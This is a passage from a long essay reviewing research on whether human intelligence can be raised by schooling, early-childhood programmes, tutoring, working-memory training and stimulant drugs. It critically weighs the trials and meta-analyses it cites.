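Studies that control for childhood scores test people at about 12 and again, on average, fifty years later. If two people had the same childhood score and the one who went to university scores higher at 60, the researchers credit the difference to education. But a childhood test is only a rough measure of ability. Suppose two girls both score 110, but one was having a bad day and would normally score 115. She is more likely to go to university and to do well at 60, so the researchers would wrongly credit some of her existing advantage to university.

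This error can be large. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024), Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues reanalysed one of the datasets in the meta-analysis, which followed people born in Britain in 1970. The usual method gave 0.86 IQ points per year of higher education. They got 0.42 after allowing for the unreliability of the test at age ten and for an adult test that was only a short numeracy quiz.

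Changes in the law avoid the problem, because a teenager's ability has no influence on when a government raises the school-leaving age. Norway lengthened compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, and different districts made the change at different times. Researchers could therefore compare young men schooled under the old and new rules, using the test they all took on entering military service at about 19. In a sample of over 100,000, they found a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling, as reported in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015).

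The average for all the reforms in the meta-analysis is lower, at 2.1 points, and applies only to pupils who would otherwise have left school as soon as they could. An extra year might do less for pupils who would have stayed until 18 anyway.

The highest estimates of schooling's effect come from studies that use the cutoff dates for starting school. If children must turn six by 1 September to start, a child born on 31 August starts a year earlier than one born two days later. Researchers first measure how much scores rise with each month of age among children in the same school year. They then compare neighbouring school years and attribute to schooling any difference in scores that age doesn't explain. The best-known study of this kind tested over 12,000 Israeli children aged about 10 to 12. Schooling improved their scores on all twelve tests, and a year of school had about twice the effect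 of being a year older.

This comparison works only if parents obey the school-entry cutoff. In Germany, parents may enrol a child early. *Assigned vs. observed relative age* (Roden, Wattie and colleagues, 2026) compared early starters in the third year with children of the same age in the second. The early starters scored 1.26 standard deviations higher on a test of mental speed, equivalent to 19 IQ points. One extra year of school can hardly explain the whole gap. German parents choose early entry, on the advice of nursery teachers, for children who seem advanced, so many were probably ahead before they started. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob excluded five studies that did not report dealing with such problems.

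They also found little sign that journals had mainly published the favourable results. One correction for this bias lowered the three estimates to 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2 points, which still leaves a clear effect in each.

### Why the estimates differ

The children in the birthday studies were still at school when they took the tests, while most people in the other studies had left decades earlier. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the 5 points are the immediate benefit and the 2 points are what remains after some of it fades. The remainder seems to last. In the studies of reforms, the estimated gain was 1.7 points for people tested at 18 and 2.4 for people tested at 71, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the studies that control for childhood scores show a decline, from 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83.

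The gain also depends on what the tests cover. Nearly half of the tests in the birthday studies covered reading, arithmetic or other things that schools teach directly, and on these a year of school added 6.2 points. On the rest, which were more like ordinary intelligence tests, it added 3.8 points.

The studies also cover different stages of education. The birthday studies cover young children, the reform studies cover mostly teenagers, and the studies that control for childhood scores cover higher education, according to Eriksson and colleagues. If school raises scores most in the youngest children, the estimates would differ even without any fading or error. Nobody has followed the children in the birthday studies into adulthood, so we can't tell how much of the difference each explanation accounts for. Estimates from individual studies vary even more. *Students’ intelligence test results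 after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*, a study of pupils during the Covid pandemic, cites estimates from 1 to 10.8 points a year.

### Twelve years are not twelve times one year

An estimate of the gain from one extra year of school, at one stage of education, does not apply to every year. If every year added 5 IQ points, twelve years would add 60, and the average child who never went to school would have an IQ of about 40, lower than Koch's PKU patients had when he diagnosed them. Some of each year's gain may also fade by the next year.

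Later years of education probably add less as well. Lövdén and colleagues suggest that most kinds of learning slow down with practice, that older students' brains may adapt less easily, and that a 20-year-old who isn't at university may have a demanding job that exercises the mind in some of the same ways. Eriksson and colleagues found that people in the British data with two years of education beyond the minimum scored more than a point higher than they would have if every year had added the same amount, which suggests that the first two years may have added more than later ones. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expected the benefit to level off eventually, but knew of no rigorous study that had tested whether the gains accumulate.

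A lasting gain of 2 points would move a person from the middle of the population to just ahead of 55% of it. That is much smaller than Chiang's step from 70 to 100, but it is still a rise in the intelligence scores of healthy people, and ordinary teachers produced it. For most of history hardly anyone stayed at school even until 14, which weakens the objection a sceptic could again raise, that schooling only repairs a deficit.

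### General intelligence or particular skills

These gains are in test scores, which can rise without a rise in general intelligence (g). If schooling raises g, pupils should improve on every kind of test, and most on the tests that depend most on g.

Ritchie and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1,091 Scots born in 1936. Nearly all of them had taken an intelligence test at 11, and they took ten varied tests at about 70. The researchers compared three statistical models. In the first, education affected the later scores only through g. In the second, it affected g and also a few of the tests directly. In the third, it had no effect on g but improved particular skills directly. The third model fitted best. In that model, education was linked to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering the details of a story. The other three all involved holding something briefly in mind, such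 as a string of digits to repeat backwards. Earlier research on the same people had also found no link between education and reaction time.

The result is not decisive, because all three models fitted the data fairly well. Almost sixty years also passed between the two rounds of testing, so school could have raised g at 16 and the effect could have faded by 70, while knowledge and habits of thought remained.

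Evidence from children appears to conflict with this. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) used the school-entry method on 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11. A year of school raised scores for vocabulary and similar knowledge by the equivalent of 3.3 IQ points, and scores for reasoning and working memory (holding and using information for a few seconds) by about 2 points each. A single score for g, calculated from the tests combined, also rose.

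However, such a score is a weighted average of the tests, so it will go up whether school improves g or improves vocabulary, reasoning and memory separately. Unlike the Scottish study, Judd and colleagues' study did not compare these two possibilities, so the two findings are compatible. Judd and colleagues' study does make it hard to argue that school teaches only facts, since nobody can do a reasoning test just by recalling facts.

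A mobile game in which players memorise a map and then steer a boat around checkpoints also provides some evidence of far transfer. Coutrot, Kievit and colleagues (2025), in *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability*, compared about 40,000 British players born shortly before and after 1957. Britain raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, and the later-born players were the first affected. They navigated better by the equivalent of 0.8 IQ points. Most pupils would have stayed until 16 anyway, so if the estimate is right, those whom the law kept at school must have gained more. The estimate is rough, though, because the players gave only their year of birth, and people who choose to play such a game are not typical of the population.

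Lövdén and colleagues think that school mostly works by teaching many fairly narrow skills and strategies. Whether this also raises g depends on what g is. If it is a single underlying capacity, the evidence suggests that school doesn't raise it directly. But g may just be the result of many abilities strengthening one another. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary can reason about more things, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of new words. In that case school could only act on particular abilities, but the benefits might then spread to others. Some studies of children have found such mutual effects. In one, reading and IQ each predicted later gains in the other, except in children with dyslexia.

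The practical question for the ladder argument is what people can do with the extra IQ points. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether IQ points gained from education improve people's work or health, as naturally higher IQ seems to. Brain research requires knowledge, reasoning and memory, so better skills in all three could make someone better at it even if their g had not changed.

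### The 1972 reform and the brain

If a year of school changes the mind permanently, the change might be visible in the brain. Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, looked for such a change using the same British reform, which raised the school leaving age for people born on or after 1 September 1957. UK Biobank, a large medical research project, has since scanned the brains of tens of thousands of people born within ten years of that date. The researchers concentrated on the few thousand born closest to it.

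They found no effect on six overall measures, including brain volume and the area and thickness of the brain's outer layer, the cortex. They also found none in 66 regions of the cortex, 27 bundles of nerve fibres or 18 deeper structures. But participants with more years of education had a larger cortical surface. Since the extra year required by law did not affect cortical surface area, the correlation probably comes from something else, such as family background or genes.

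This is good evidence that a year of school doesn't permanently enlarge the brain, but weaker evidence against small effects. Only about 10% of these volunteers stayed on because of the law, compared with about 25% of the whole population. Even if each of those who stayed on because of it had gained 0.2 standard deviations in cortical area, the average for all volunteers born after the cutoff would have risen by only 0.02. The scans also took place about 46 years later. Judd and Kievit suggest that the brain may expand while someone is learning and then shrink back, leaving changes too fine for a scanner to detect.

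The finding also casts little doubt on the gains in test scores, since a person can learn to read music without any lasting change that a scanner would show. But it fits the idea that school gives people better methods of thinking rather than a better brain. Of the two, methods seem more likely to run into a limit set by the brain that uses them.

### Better schools

Children start school with different abilities, partly for genetic reasons, and schooling might widen or narrow these differences. Judd and colleagues found that children gained about the same from an extra year of school whatever their family background or polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.

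The quality of the school may matter slightly more. In *The genetic lottery goes to school*, Cheesman, Borgen and colleagues (2025) used a polygenic score for years of education to study 30,939 Norwegian children. They controlled for the parents' scores, so the remaining differences between children's scores depended only on which copies of their parents' genes they happened to inherit. They rated each school by how much progress its pupils made compared with similar pupils elsewhere.

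At an average Norwegian school, children whose polygenic score was one standard deviation higher scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in reading at about age 14. At a school one standard deviation better than average, the advantage was about 0.22. Better schools therefore narrowed the genetic gap in reading by around 6%, but they did not narrow the gap in numeracy. With the fullest set of controls, the estimate for reading was the same size but no longer statistically significant. Going to the better school raised reading by only 0.05 standard deviations on average. The tests also covered school subjects rather than intelligence. If Norwegian schools are typical, sending every child to a good one would help the weakest readers a little more than the others, but the gains would be small for everyone.

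### Perry and Abecedarian

Some psychologists have argued that school starts too late, and that a child's first five years are the best time to raise intelligence. The most famous tests of this idea are two American experiments from the 1960s and 1970s.

Researchers on the Perry Preschool Project in Ypsilanti, Michigan, chose 123 poor black children aged three or four with IQs of roughly 70 to 85, almost exactly the people Chiang asks about. They assigned 58 of the children to a preschool, mostly at random, but later moved a few between groups, for example when a mother's job made it hard for her to take part. The preschool group attended for two and a half hours each weekday morning, usually for two school years, and a teacher visited each child's home once a week.

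The preschool group started with an average IQ of about 79 and reached about 95 by age five. The other group had risen to only about 83, so preschool seemed to have raised IQ by about 12 points. By age eight the gap had nearly disappeared, and at ten both groups averaged about 85.

The children nevertheless did better in life. When researchers interviewed them at 40, 77% of the preschool group had finished high school, against 60% of the others, and 36% had been arrested five or more times, against 55%. The preschool probably did not produce a lasting rise in general intelligence. The economist James Heckman, who has reanalysed the data, credits much of the benefit to changes in behaviour and motivation.

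The Abecedarian Project in North Carolina started with younger children and provided far more. It recruited 111 infants from poor families, nearly all of them black, and randomly assigned 57 to full-time, year-round day care from the first months of life until age five. Their caregivers played educational games with them, many designed to develop language. The other families received free infant formula and help from social workers.

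At age three, the day-care children were about 17 IQ points ahead of the others. The gap shrank to about 5 points at 12. At 21, the day-care group had an average IQ of 89.7, compared with 85.2 for the others, and 36% had gone to a four-year college, compared with 14%.

A lasting gain of 4.5 points from five years of full-time care is less than a point a year, and the programme may not have caused all of it. The psychologist Herman Spitz pointed out that the day-care group was already ahead in infancy, by about as much as it was after five years. Either the first few months of care produced nearly all the gain, or chance had put slightly abler babies in that group, which can easily happen with 111 children.

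### Why gains fade

The benefits of early-childhood programmes usually fade. Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2017) found that the average benefit fell by about half within a year of the programme ending. Lövdén and colleagues report that it falls fastest in the first few years. In 2015 the psychologist John Protzko combined randomised trials with more than 7,500 children to find out why. He found that the children from the programmes lose their advantage, rather than the other children catching up when they start school. Because IQ compares children with others of the same age, their scores could fall without their forgetting anything, if they learn more slowly once the extra teaching stops.

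This counts against the idea that gains in intelligence lead to further gains. If a child with 12 extra points learned faster because of them, or looked for more interesting books and friends, the gap should widen after the programme ended. Protzko concluded that the results don't fit such self-reinforcing growth, and that children's intelligence adapts to the current demands of their surroundings.

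It would also explain why other gains last. The Romanian children who went into foster care kept living in families after the experiment ended. People who stay at school longer often go on to more complex jobs, which Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest may maintain the benefit. The Perry children, by contrast, left a good preschool for ordinary schools in a poor neighbourhood. If this is right, a short programme can't permanently raise intelligence unless it also changes the child's later environment.

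### Bloom's two sigmas

The largest gain anyone has claimed for ordinary teaching comes from "The 2 Sigma Problem", a 1984 paper by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor did two standard deviations better than pupils in a normal class, which put the average tutored child ahead of 98% of the class. On an IQ test, that gain would be 30 points, the same as Chiang's step.

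But Bloom's pupils didn't take IQ tests. The claim rested mainly on experiments by two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who had children taught probability or map-making for about three weeks and then tested them on that topic. A large difference is much easier to produce on a short, unfamiliar topic than in reading or mathematics as a whole, where children already differ because of years of learning. The tutored pupils also took extra tests, had their mistakes corrected, and had to reach a high mark before moving on, so the tutor was not their only advantage.

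Later trials have found that tutoring works, though far less well than this. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020) combined 96 randomised trials and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, less than a fifth of Bloom's figure. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) collected 265 trials. In those most like the large programmes that American schools run, gains on standardised tests were only a third to a half as large as in the whole collection. These are still good results by the standards of education research, but they are gains in school subjects such as mathematics, and leave open whether tutoring makes a child any better at thinking about something else.

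## Training memory and reasoning

Some psychologists have tried to train the capacities that people use for thinking about any subject, such as memory and reasoning. If this worked, it would be the simplest form of self-improvement, because anyone with a computer could do it alone and see results within weeks. Such training is also a good test of the objection that people have failed to raise their intelligence only because brains are hard to change, since psychologists can try an exercise one month and an improved version the next.

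### The theory and the exercise

Most of this research has focused on training working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds while we use it. People with good working memories tend to be good at reasoning. According to *Enhancing Intelligence*, the two abilities share a limit on how much a person can keep active in the mind, whether that is separate items in a memory task, such as digits, or relations between items in a reasoning task, such as the rule that connects one shape to the next. If training could raise that limit, people should reason better even about problems that look nothing like the exercise.

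The correlation between working memory and reasoning doesn't prove that training working memory would improve reasoning. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but stretching your arms would not lengthen your legs. As *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* explains, training can test whether better working memory causes better reasoning.

The best-known exercise is the dual n-back. In the version that Millisecond's *Dual Task Adaptive N-Back Task* describes, a square appears in one of eight places on a screen while a voice reads out one of eight letters. The player presses one key if the square is where it was n steps earlier, and another if the letter is the same as n steps earlier. A short run with n = 2 might go like this:

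| Step | Square | Letter | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | K | None |
| 2 | Bottom right | T | None |
| 3 | Top left | R | Square matches step 1 |
| 4 | Middle left | T | Letter matches step 2 |
| 5 | Top left | R | Both match step 3 |

At step 5, the player has to compare the new square and letter with those from step 3, while remembering those from step 4 for step 6 and the new ones for step 7. The program raises n when the player does well, so the exercise never becomes easy.

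### The 2008 experiment

*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues, 2008) reported that this exercise raised fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. Four groups of young adults trained for about 25 minutes a day for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Their scores on a reasoning test rose more than those of people who had not trained, and the groups that trained for more days gained more. The result was surprising because decades of research had found that practice on one task rarely helps with a very different one.

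Moody (2009), in *Can intelligence be increased by training on a task of working memory?*, accepted that the scores had risen but not that anyone had become more intelligent. Three of the four groups took a test of 29 puzzles that get steadily harder. People normally have 45 minutes for it, but Jaeggi and colleagues allowed 10. Most of the participants in these groups got fewer than 14 puzzles right and had no time for the difficult ones, so the test mainly measured how fast they could solve the easy ones. Each puzzle also required them to keep track of 15 figures in a grid, and half of the training consisted of remembering where a square had been on a screen, so the training may have been good practice for this particular test.

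The group that trained for only eight days took a different test, Raven's Matrices, and hardly improved. Jaeggi and colleagues attributed this to too little training. But a Raven's puzzle has only nine figures, so it may depend less on the skill people had practised. Because this group had both the shortest training and a different test, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

The comparison groups also improved, by about half as much as the trained groups, presumably because they were taking the test for the second time. The rest of the trained groups' gain could still have come from expectations. People who have trained for weeks may expect to do better and try harder, while a passive control group, which does nothing between the two tests, has no such reason to. Researchers can address this with an active control group, which does some other exercise instead. Psychonomic Society's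 *Training of intelligence* gives the examples of an easy version of the same memory task and a general knowledge quiz.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Several teams tried again with better controls. In *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) compared dual n-back training with visual search practice and with no training, and found no gain in fluid intelligence. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013) gave young adults 20 sessions of either dual n-back or an exercise in tracking moving objects. Both groups got much better at their own exercise and were still better six months later, but neither improved on anything else, including other tests of working memory.

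Studies of other exercises and age groups found similar results. *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence* (Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues, 2013) tested training on span tasks, in which people remember a list while doing something distracting. The training helped with similar tasks that used different material, but not with reasoning. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) compared five weeks of n-back with training in mental speed among 57 people aged 30 to 60, and also found no benefit to reasoning.

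Jaeggi and her colleagues got a more positive result in their own experiment with an active control group. Scientific American's *New Cognitive Training Study Takes on the Critics* describes the experiment, in which some people trained their working memory while others learned trivia. Only the memory group got better at reasoning about shapes, even though the memory exercise had not involved shapes.

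These results are mixed partly because the trials are small. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) found a median of about 20 people in each group. A trial of that size can reliably detect only gains of about 0.9 standard deviations, or 13 IQ points, or more. Detecting a more believable gain of 4.5 points would require about 175 people in each group. The failed replications could therefore easily have missed a gain of 3 or 4 points. But a small trial reaches statistical significance only when the measured gain is large, so the gains measured in the successful trials are probably too high.

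### What the trials show together

A meta-analysis gets around this by averaging many trials, with more weight for the larger ones. Sala and colleagues averaged the results of 14 meta-analyses, covering 21,968 people. They calculated how much the meta-analyses would differ by chance alone, given how many people took part. If the observed differences are no larger than that, there is no reason to think that training works better for children than for adults, or that chess lessons work better than music lessons.

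They averaged the results in several ways, including across all trials and across only those that gave the control group a demanding activity. They then corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. If small trials show larger gains than big ones, some small trials with disappointing results probably went unpublished, and researchers can use the trend to estimate the gain in a perfectly precise trial.

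Average effect in standard deviations:

| Training and outcome | All trials | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory training, on other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working memory training, on reasoning, language and other abilities | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, with video games, music, chess and exercise games added | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

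Training does produce near transfer, which was larger in children than in adults. Far transfer was almost 2 IQ points with all trials included, but close to zero without the trials that had weak controls. Differences in far transfer between types of training and between age groups were no larger than chance would produce.

When the methods of correcting for publication bias disagreed and found no clear effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the estimate closest to zero, which favoured their conclusion. This matters little for the overall result, because the average gain with active controls was only about half an IQ point before any correction. It matters slightly more for healthy adults, whose uncorrected average gain was 0.09 standard deviations, or a little over 1 IQ point. The evidence can't exclude a gain that small.

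Gobet and Sala (2023), in *Cognitive training*, conclude more bluntly that "far-transfer effects do not exist." They put the placebo effect in working memory training at up to 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations, enough to account for the whole apparent gain. A laboratory in Padua, for example, repeatedly found medium to large benefits in older people, but its control groups often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. When other researchers compared the same training with a demanding visual search exercise, they found no far transfer.

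Researchers dispute whether control groups make this much difference. In 2020 Au and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses and found no meaningful difference between active and passive controls. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some trials more than once and treated undemanding activities as active controls. They also object that it mixed near transfer, where they find little or no placebo effect, with far transfer, where they find one. This last objection seems the most important, because averaging the two could easily hide an effect that occurs in only one.

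### Do some programmes work better than others?

In 2019, 48 researchers who study cognitive training objected to treating it as a single thing. They argued that different programmes will have different effects, so an average across all of them tells you little about any one. Gobet and Sala answer that if some programmes worked and others didn't, the results would vary by more than chance, and they don't. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims a large benefit for one programme, but the trials are so small that a slightly better programme would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

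The best evidence for such a difference comes from *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026), which combined 208 measured effects from 55 studies with 3,492 people in total. It separated span training, in which people remember a list and then repeat it, from updating training such as n-back, in which people must keep replacing old items with new ones. Updating training improved performance on span tasks by 0.18 standard deviations, while span training improved updating by only 0.05, which is not statistically different from zero. Fu and colleagues suggest that updating uses everything a span task needs and more, so practising the harder task also helps with the easier one.

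They also collected 302 effects on abilities other than working memory, including mathematics, mental speed and intelligence. Updating training improved these abilities by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, and span training by 0.01. The results were similar for intelligence tests alone. On an IQ test, a gain of 0.12 standard deviations would be 1.8 points.

This challenges Gobet and Sala less than it seems to, because Fu and colleagues included studies with any kind of control group. Sala and colleagues also found 0.12 for far transfer before they excluded studies with weak controls, so most of the gain could be a placebo effect. That would not obviously explain why updating training produced larger gains than span training, since both groups knew they were training. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, and only 11 of the studies measured span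 training's effect on other abilities.

Another idea is to train several abilities at once. Nguyen, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, argue that this should exercise more of the brain and so have wider benefits. They cite an experiment with a game called Hotel Plastisse, in which only people who practised three different skills got better at a test of attention. Gobet and Sala include this experiment among programmes that have produced no compelling evidence of far transfer. Some researchers have combined training with electrical stimulation of the brain.

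### Do some people benefit more than others?

Defenders of training also point out that an average can hide people who gain a lot. In 2011 Jaeggi and colleagues reported that those who improved most at n-back also improved most at reasoning. Gobet and Sala object that such a correlation can arise without a benefit from training. For instance, someone who is tired at the first session and alert at the last will improve on both tests. People with low starting scores also tend to gain more, but at least part of that is regression to the mean, as with the adopted French children.

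Gobet and Sala add that if the average effect is zero and some people benefit, training must make others less intelligent, which they consider absurd. This argument would be decisive if we knew the average was exactly zero. But if one person in ten gained 4.5 IQ points and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.45 points, or 0.03 standard deviations. Sala and colleagues found an effect of that size for working memory training with active controls, before correcting for publication bias. To show that such people exist, researchers would have to predict who will benefit, then randomly assign those people to training or a control group.

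### Higher scores without greater ability

People who practice n-back may simply learn tricks, such as repeating the last few letters under their breath, picturing the squares as a path, or guessing when unsure. These tricks are useful in other tasks with letters and squares, which would explain near transfer, but they don't help people judge whether an argument is valid.

Sala and colleagues think working memory training usually makes people better only at a certain kind of task. Working memory is closely related to reasoning, so they argue that if training really enlarged it, reasoning should improve as well, and it doesn't. This is plausible, but it assumes that working memory causes good reasoning, which is what the trials set out to test. In some trials, working memory may really have grown without having much effect on reasoning. Either way, the training would do little to make people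 more intelligent.

The correlation can be misleading. *Unraveling the Link Between n‐Back Working Memory and Algebraic Ability in Adolescents* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese students who did better at n-back also did better at algebra. When 28 students then practised n-back for 20 days, their working memory scores went up, but they got no better at algebra than students who had done another exercise or none. The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

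Gobet and Sala recommend giving people several different tests of the same ability, to distinguish a real improvement from a trick that helps on only one test. A year of school does better by this standard than n-back training, though it takes far longer.

Someone who has worked up from 2-back to 6-back is no better at designing the next mental exercise unless the practice has also improved her reasoning. Even if she gained 1.8 IQ points, the most favourable estimate, she would need a better exercise to gain more, because longer training doesn't seem to help. In the studies that Fu and colleagues collected, people who did up to five hours of updating training gained 0.20 standard deviations on span tasks and those who did more gained 0.18, so the gains seem to reach a low plateau after one round.

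### A gain that appeared later

One trial with children does not fit this pattern well. In *The Impact of Working Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2020) found that training improved working memory immediately. Reading, geometry and scores on Raven's test also improved, but gradually, and the full gains appeared only after 12 to 13 months. Three to four years after the training, the trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

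Sala and colleagues could not have detected this delayed effect, because they used only tests taken immediately after training. The delay is also hard to explain as a placebo effect, which should be strongest right after training. A child who can hold more in mind may follow lessons better, and so learn more each month. If so, one mental gain helped to produce another, whereas the gains from early-childhood programmes usually fade.

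It is still a single trial, and other researchers need to repeat it. The children also became better at controlling their impulses, which could have helped them at school without making them more intelligent. They used their gains to learn more of what their teachers already knew and did not invent a better exercise than the one they were given.

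## Drugs and brain stimulation

Drugs act directly on the brain, and a researcher can measure a pill's effect within hours, whereas testing the effect of a gene or a kind of schooling takes years. If a drug could make healthy people more intelligent, we might expect someone to have found it by now.

Higher test scores are hard to interpret. A student who has slept for only four hours will probably reason better after a cup of coffee, and a bored student may do better if offered £100 for a good result, but neither has become more intelligent. A drug that raised intelligence would help people who were already rested and trying hard, and it would help them solve difficult problems as well as stay alert.

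### How the common drugs work

Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain while we are awake and makes us sleepy. The other popular "smart drugs" act mainly on dopamine and noradrenaline, which carry signals between neurons and influence wakefulness and motivation. A neuron that releases dopamine normally takes it back in through a protein called a transporter. Methylphenidate (Ritalin), which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), blocks the transporter, so the dopamine acts for longer. Amphetamine also blocks the transporter and makes neurons release more dopamine.

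Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, blocks the dopamine transporter only weakly. According to *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (2015), it also indirectly raises levels of several other chemicals, including histamine and orexin, which help keep people awake.

### Effects on test scores

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of single doses of modafinil, methylphenidate or d-amphetamine (the more potent form of amphetamine) in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. The table gives the average advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, with the equivalent in IQ points in brackets. Bold figures are statistically significant.

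| Task | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Amphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | **0.12 (2)** | **0.21 (3)** | 0.21 (3) |
| Recall | 0.09 (1) | **0.43 (6)** | −0.10 (−2) |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 (−2) | **0.42 (6)** | 1.08 (16) |
| Holding back a response | 0.27 (4) | **0.27 (4)** | 0.21 (3) |
| Updating working memory | **0.28 (4)** | 0.06 (1) | 0.03 (0) |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 (3) | −0.14 (−2) | −0.01 (0) |
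| Selective attention | −0.01 (0) | 0.03 (0) | 0.98 (15) |

The IQ figures rest on the far too generous assumption that a gain on one task is worth as much as the same gain on a whole IQ test. Suppose a test has ten equally weighted parts that correlate with one another at 0.45, and methylphenidate adds 0.43 standard deviations to one of them. The total score rises by only 0.06 standard deviations, less than 1 IQ point. The participants were also mostly in their twenties, and many were probably students, whose abilities vary less than those of the whole population. This makes any improvement look larger in standard deviations. Any gain also probably wears off with the drug.

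Methylphenidate has the best record of the three. It helped people remember and concentrate, but it did not clearly improve working memory, which is more closely related to reasoning. Modafinil's one clear benefit was in updating working memory, but chance alone would produce at least one result that strong across eight kinds of task about a fifth of the time.

Amphetamine's average effect was the same as methylphenidate's, but results varied so much between studies that the true average could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.47. Roberts and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that amphetamine doesn't improve thinking at all. Amphetamine's very large figures for attention come from only two or three studies each. Another 22 papers didn't report the numbers needed for the calculation, and many of them found no effect, so the true averages for all three drugs may be lower.

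The psychologists Irena Ilieva, Joseph Boland and Martha Farah tested more directly whether Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, affects intelligence. *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall*, a later pilot study, reports that they found no significant effect on intelligence, memory, creativity or scholastic achievement, although participants felt their thinking had improved. Their experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, according to *Enhancement stimulants*, but could easily have missed a gain of 3 IQ points.

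Caffeine's average benefit looks larger than that of any of these drugs, but caffeine seems to help people answer quickly more than it helps them answer correctly. *Acute caffeine intervention and cognitive performance* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 trials with a total of 250 people aged 20 or under and found an average benefit of 0.41 standard deviations, or about 6 IQ points by the same generous conversion. The benefit was 0.55 (8 points) for attention, 0.5 (7 or 8 points) for speed and 0.34 (5 points) for executive function, which includes planning and self-control. For accuracy, it was only 0.21 (3 points).

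In ten of the 14 trials, participants had also gone at least 12 hours without caffeine, so for regular coffee drinkers, part of the benefit may have been relief from withdrawal. Niu and colleagues found no sign that people's usual intake made a difference, but only seven of the trials had recorded it.

### More awake or more intelligent?

If caffeine works mainly by keeping people awake, it should help tired people most. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a review of trials under military conditions, found that caffeine improved performance on logical reasoning and other complex tasks by 0.54 standard deviations in people who were short of sleep. Rested people may gain much less. *Caffeine*, a review of the drug's effects on healthy and injured brains, describes data from up to 434,900 British adults, in which those who had recently had caffeine reacted faster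 but scored lower on fluid intelligence. Tired people are more likely to drink coffee, so the lower scores don't mean that caffeine harmed their reasoning.

Brain scans suggest that prescription stimulants also work by keeping people awake and interested. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of 337 American children who had taken a stimulant that morning with those of more than 5,000 who had not. The study measured how closely activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together. The drugs were associated with differences in regions involved in wakefulness and reward, but not in the networks that direct attention. The pattern resembled that of children who slept longer, and the drugs seemed to cancel the effects of short sleep on school grades.

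Nobody had randomly assigned these children to take stimulants, so Kay and colleagues also scanned five healthy adults with and without 40 mg of methylphenidate, and found the same main changes. Five people is a very small sample, but each spent about three hours in the scanner, which makes the measurements more reliable. If this is right, a student on Ritalin concentrates better because the work feels more worthwhile, not because the drug has improved her ability to pay attention.

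In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave 75 students 35 minutes to study four short texts and tested them on the texts the next day. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. The groups averaged 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 points out of 72, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

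The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Students who took the drug before the exam scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than the placebo group, but with 25 people in each group, the trial was too small to show whether a difference of that size came from the drug or from chance.

### More effort, less method

Memory tests and short exams leave out much of what makes real problems hard. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested how the same three drugs affect performance on the knapsack problem, in which a person must choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry.

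Suppose the bag holds 10 kg. One item weighs 6 kg and is worth £13, and two others weigh 5 kg each and are worth £10 each. The best choice is the two 5 kg items, which are worth £20 together. An obvious shortcut is to start with the item worth most per kilogram, but that gives only £13, because neither of the other items then fits. The problems in the experiment had 10 or 12 items. With 12 items there are 4,096 combinations, far too many to check in the four minutes allowed, so people need a systematic way to search.

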